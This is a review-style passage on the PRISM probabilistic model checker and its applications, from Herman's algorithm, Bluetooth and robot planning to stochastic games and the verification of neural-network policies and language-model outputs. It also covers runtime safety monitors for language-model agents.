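JANI and the PRISM language both describe a model through its components and rules, from which each tool must work out the individual states. A file in the UMB ("unified Markov binary") format instead lists every state, the choices available in it and the possible outcomes of each choice, together with probabilities, rewards and labels. Before UMB, researchers had to use text formats specific to one tool or write out every state in a language such as PRISM's, which produced huge files that were slow to read.

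PRISM has supported UMB since version 4.10. Storm and mcsta also support it, so users can combine the strengths of different tools. In an example from Andriushchenko and colleagues, Storm built a model of an attack on Bitcoin with 11,475 states, reduced it to an equivalent one with 7,551, and saved it, all in under three seconds. mcsta then took 13 seconds to compute the answer to a query about the model. When they used Storm for the whole analysis, they stopped it after two minutes without a result.

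UMB should also make it easier to investigate why tools give different results. The organisers of QComp 2019 found one wrong reference result, caused by an error in translating the model. If two tools read the same UMB file and still give different results, the cause is more likely to be in their calculations or settings. But the format does not address state-space explosion, since the file must list every state, and it does not yet cover probabilistic timed automata.

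This makes "adoption of PRISM" hard to define or measure. A team that wrote a model in PRISM's language, built it with Storm and solved it with mcsta would be using PRISM's language but not its software, and would not appear in PRISM's download figures. A team that uses STAMINA may be running PRISM's code without thinking of itself as a PRISM user. There is strong evidence that the language is a standard among researchers, because developers of competing tools support it and say so. For the program itself, a named user's account of what they analysed with it and what they did with the answer is stronger evidence than downloads or citations.

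## Case studies, from network protocols to autonomous systems

### Checking fixed designs

Herman's algorithm lets a ring of identical computers recover from a bad state without outside help. In a good state, exactly one computer has a token, which gives it some privilege over the others. Each computer stores one bit, and has a token if its bit equals the previous computer's. At every step, each computer with a token tosses a coin to choose its next bit, and the others copy the previous computer's bit. Each token therefore stays put or moves one place, and two tokens that meet disappear. The number of computers must be odd, which keeps the number of tokens odd, so at least one always remains.

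In 2005, the computer scientists McIver and Morgan conjectured that the slowest recovery always begins with exactly three tokens. Recovery can be faster with more tokens because crowded tokens collide sooner. In a ring of five, it takes an average of 2.93 steps from five tokens and 3.2 from the worst arrangement of three.

In *Quantitative analysis with the probabilistic model checker PRISM*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2005) modelled the algorithm as a DTMC for rings of 3 to 19 computers. PRISM confirmed that the ring recovers with probability 1 from every starting state, and the expected times fitted the conjecture. PRISM covered the largest ring's half a million or so starting states in a single analysis, while a simulator would have needed separate runs for each. The pattern does not hold for another ring protocol in the same paper, where tokens can move in either direction and the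 expected time rises with the number of tokens.

PRISM's results for nine ring sizes could not prove the claim for all rings. According to the 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a proof came in 2016, after a series of papers had gradually tightened the bounds. PRISM's results had therefore supported a true claim for more than ten years before it was proved. The case was unusually favourable because the algorithm is itself a mathematical object and the model leaves nothing out.

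PRISM has been used to analyse how Bluetooth devices find each other. Two devices hop between frequencies, and one must happen to be listening on the frequency that the other is using. Researchers modelled this process as several discrete-time Markov chains, each with more than 10^10 states, which PRISM could handle because the models were regular enough for decision diagrams. They compared variants of the protocol specification and also varied their own modelling assumptions, which showed how much the results depended on those assumptions. The survey mentions no comparison with measurements from real devices.

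NAND multiplexing is a way to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The designer replaces each logic gate with many copies and adds restorative stages, which push the copies' outputs back towards the majority value. Analysis of a DTMC in PRISM showed how slight changes in the components' reliability affect the circuit's, and exposed a flaw in an earlier analysis of the design. Both analyses were calculations, so the result is not evidence that real nanoscale components fail in the way the model assumes.

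The FGF (fibroblast growth factor) pathway is a chain of reactions through which cells respond to a growth signal. Researchers modelled it as a CTMC to study how individual components of the pathway affect the signal, and laboratory experiments later supported the results. In two other biological studies in the survey, on heat treatment for cancer and on how sperm cells navigate, the results agreed with what researchers already believed or had observed. The FGF study is stronger evidence because its results came before the experiments, and a modeller who already knows the answer can adjust a model until it fits. The survey does not say how closely the FGF predictions matched the experiments.

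Companies have also used probabilistic model checking. Fujitsu researchers used PRISM to plan how to move running virtual machines between servers while meeting performance guarantees, according to the 2024 history by Kwiatkowska and colleagues. ABB researchers used discrete-time Markov chains (DTMCs) to assess the reliability of an industrial control system with more than 100 components. Neither the history nor the survey reports whether the results changed a product.

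### From checking a design to finding a strategy

When PRISM computes a maximum probability for an MDP, it can also return the strategy that achieves that maximum. Over the past decade or so, much of the applied work has moved from checking designs to finding strategies.

One example in the 2024 history is about scheduling six computing tasks on two processors. If every task takes a fixed time, the best schedule is a fixed timetable. With random task times, that timetable takes 13.19 picoseconds on average. PRISM found a strategy that averages 12.23 picoseconds, about 7% less, by adjusting later choices according to which tasks finish early. The energy saving was under 0.1%.

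The researchers then added a third processor, which was faster but could fail and force a task to start again. For a failure probability of 0.5, the strategy with the lowest expected energy use uses this processor for the first task, and uses it again, for the fourth task, only if the first attempt succeeds.

For a mobile robot, the states of the MDP can be places on a map and the actions can be moves between them, each with some chance of failing. The task, such as visiting three sensors in any order while avoiding a certain area, can be written as a temporal-logic formula. A robot's task usually has several objectives, so researchers often use multi-objective model checking. Suppose a short route succeeds with probability 0.90 and takes 2 minutes, while a long one succeeds with probability 0.99 and takes 5. If the operator requires a success rate of at least 0.945, the fastest strategy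 is to choose each route with probability 0.5, which takes 3.5 minutes on average.

The STRANDS project used this method in mobile robots that it deployed for long periods in everyday places such as offices and care homes. Their control software repeatedly ran multi-objective model checking on MDPs, and computed new strategies as the map of the building changed. This is much more demanding than a one-off analysis, because the model checker has to return an answer while the robot is working. The 2024 history lists long-running mobile robots among PRISM's applications.

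In 2022, researchers used probabilistic model checking to plan how an autonomous underwater vehicle should collect data from a network of sensors. In a real-world trial, the resulting strategies outperformed the existing hand-designed ones. This is better evidence than a high probability computed from a model, because the model's assumptions may not hold at sea. But Kwiatkowska and colleagues do not report the size of the improvement or name the model checker, and one trial cannot show how well the strategies would work in other waters.

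### Poor sensors and other agents

In a partially observable MDP, some states look identical to the robot, and its strategy can use only its past observations and actions. In an example from the 2022 review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot on a small grid cannot tell two squares apart. It has to move east from one and south from the other, so a strategy that always makes the same move in both cannot reach the goal safely. A strategy with memory can go east twice and then south.

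The second move east helps because the first can fail. If a move works with probability 0.6 and a robot that has already arrived stays put, the robot is in the right square with probability 0.6 after one attempt and 0.84 after two. These probabilities are called the robot's belief. Beliefs can take infinitely many values, and no algorithm can always find the exact answer to questions without a deadline, so PRISM returns a lower and an upper bound.

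PRISM-games analyses stochastic games between several decision-makers. It first came out in 2013, according to the 2024 history, and its latest version is 3.2.1, from January 2024, according to the PRISM-games download page. Players can take turns or, since version 3.0 in 2020, move at the same time. A typical question is whether a human operator can guarantee a probability of at least 0.6 that a robot reaches its target without crashing, whatever the robot does. Researchers studying a drone partly controlled by a human used such a game to plot mission time against the risk of entering restricted zones, for operators of different accuracy.

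Treating every other player as an opponent is often too pessimistic. Two robots that meet at a narrow doorway both need to get through, and neither gains from a crash. PRISM-games can look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. One equilibrium at the doorway is for the first robot to go and the second to wait, because the second would crash if it went and the first would only lose time if it waited. When there are several equilibria, PRISM-games picks one with the best total result for all players.

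A strategy computed against an opponent keeps its guarantee whatever the others do, while the figures for an equilibrium hold only if everyone follows it, which a robot from another manufacturer might not do. Equilibria also take a lot of computation to find, and according to the 2022 review this is the main limit on games with simultaneous moves.

### When the model is wrong

PRISM's guarantees apply only to the model, so a robot can still fail if the model has the wrong probabilities or leaves out something that can happen. Wrong probabilities are a bigger problem when PRISM is used to find a strategy, because it picks the actions that look best in the model, and some look best only because someone overestimated their chance of success.

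Suppose a robot has completed route A in 18 of 20 attempts and route B in 850 of 1,000. The estimated success probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, so the best strategy in an ordinary MDP is to take A. But a standard statistical bound, with 99% confidence, puts A's true probability between 0.54 and 1, and B's between 0.80 and 0.90. With these ranges in an interval MDP, PRISM can look for the strategy with the highest worst-case probability of success, which is to take B, with a guarantee of 0.80.

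More data narrows the ranges, and researchers have used interval MDPs to learn strategies from samples while keeping a guarantee at each stage. They have also used interval MDPs to control underwater vehicles when the distribution of the disturbances is unknown. The guarantee is still statistical. In a model with 1,000 ranges, each at 99% confidence, up to ten on average could miss the true value, so a guarantee for the whole model requires wider ranges or more data.

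Conditions can also change after the data are collected. Updating the model at run time, as the STRANDS robots did, deals with gradual changes such as a corridor becoming busier. It is less useful for rare disasters, because the robot learns about them only when they happen. Even 1,000 attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of 0.3%.

None of these methods helps when the model leaves out something that could happen. A model with no staircase can't predict a fall down one, whatever range of probabilities it uses. Modellers can add more detail, but state-space explosion limits how much, and efficiency is still a major limitation for complex real-world systems, according to the 2022 review. The best protection is to also test the strategy outside the model, as the underwater team did.

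### Learnt policies

The 2022 review also acknowledged that none of the models it described could represent agents that learn and adapt. It is easier to check a policy after training, when it no longer changes. FUN2MODEL, the deep-learning project under Kwiatkowska's 2019 European Research Council grant, funded both the review and the 2025 survey.

If the environment has a manageable number of states, a program can treat the trained network as a black box. It builds the model state by state, as PRISM does, but follows only the action that the network picks in each state. The result is a DTMC, which a model checker can analyse. COOL-MC does this with models written in the PRISM language, but uses Storm for the checking.

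*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) gives results for a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning on Frozen Lake, a standard test problem. The agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes, and each move goes in the intended direction only about a third of the time. The policy falls into a hole with probability 0.18. This figure takes into account all 14 states the policy can reach, so it has no sampling error.

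Continuous states, such as positions or speeds, cannot be listed individually. A 2022 method described in the 2024 history of PRISM divides the state space into regions and finds a range in each region for the probability that the neural network picks each action. This gives an interval MDP. If the ranges are too wide to be useful, the method samples 1,000 points in a region and splits the region where the network's behaviour differs most.

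Other systems use a neural network only for perception. Researchers have included the uncertainty of such networks in models of mobile robots and of cars that monitor the driver's attention. For example, if a network misses a distracted driver 5% of the time, the model can have a branch with probability 0.05 in which the car wrongly assumes the driver is alert. This error rate comes from test data, so it may be wrong for drivers unlike those in the tests.

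### Language models

Gross and colleagues used the same black-box method on language models. They described each state in words, asked the model for one action, and fixed the random seed so that the same state always produced the same answer. They tested five small models, ranging from 1.5 billion to about 7 billion parameters. On Frozen Lake, four of the five fell into a hole with probability 0.96 or more. In a taxi problem, three of the five were certain to run out of fuel.

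The fifth model on Frozen Lake, Mistral, could reach only four squares and never reached the goal, which is six moves from the start. Its probability of falling into a hole was 0, compared with 0.18 for the trained policy. Always choosing "up" would produce exactly this result. The property only required avoiding the holes, so a policy could satisfy it without reaching the goal. A better requirement would combine safety with reaching the goal.

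These results are also a poor guide to what current models can do. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) asked two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, to write the weights of a small policy network directly, without training it. The environments were again in the PRISM language, and the model checker was again Storm. In all 18 runs across three environments, the first working network achieved the best probability that any policy could.

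Another of Gross's tests, in which the policy had to satisfy a requirement about keeping a reserve of fuel, shows why checking is still useful. After a round of corrections, one network chose the best action in 98.4% of the states in a dataset but no longer met the requirement. A few wrong choices are enough to violate it if they are in states that the policy often passes through. The language model repaired the network in one round once it received the model checker's result.

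A tool called LLMCHECKER instead checks the text a language model generates. It builds a DTMC in which each state is a piece of text and each transition adds a token (a word or part of a word). A language model has thousands of possible next tokens, so the tool keeps only the most likely ones and assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state. It writes the DTMC in the PRISM language and uses Storm to check it.

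In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) gave several language models the opening "The player won because" and checked the next five tokens for gendered words. For Mistral-7B, the probability was 0.0365 for male-associated text and 0.0030 for female-associated text. Building and checking the probabilistic model for the male-associated figure took more than 13 hours.

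The tool kept tokens until they covered 80% of the probability at each step, or until it had 15. Over five steps, the retained sequences may therefore cover as little as 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the total probability, and less if the limit of 15 applied. The figures are exact for the shortened process but are best read as lower bounds for the language model. An ordinary reply is also far longer than five tokens.

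Few studies have applied this kind of analysis to language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with external tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in such agents. Only one, ProbGuard, was based on a Markov model. It builds a DTMC from records of an agent's behaviour and warns when a violation becomes likely. In driving tests it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning with no false alarms, and it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% in household agents. AgentGuard, which was not among the 38, learns an MDP while the agent is running and applies probabilistic model checking to it.

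A model checker also needs a correct requirement, and language models are unreliable at writing one. In a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language had valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. A check against a mistranslated requirement can pass an unsafe plan. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably get the meaning right more often. The survey may also have found few Markov-based studies partly because its search was incomplete. Dantas and colleagues later found ten eligible studies that the search had missed, including AgentGuard.
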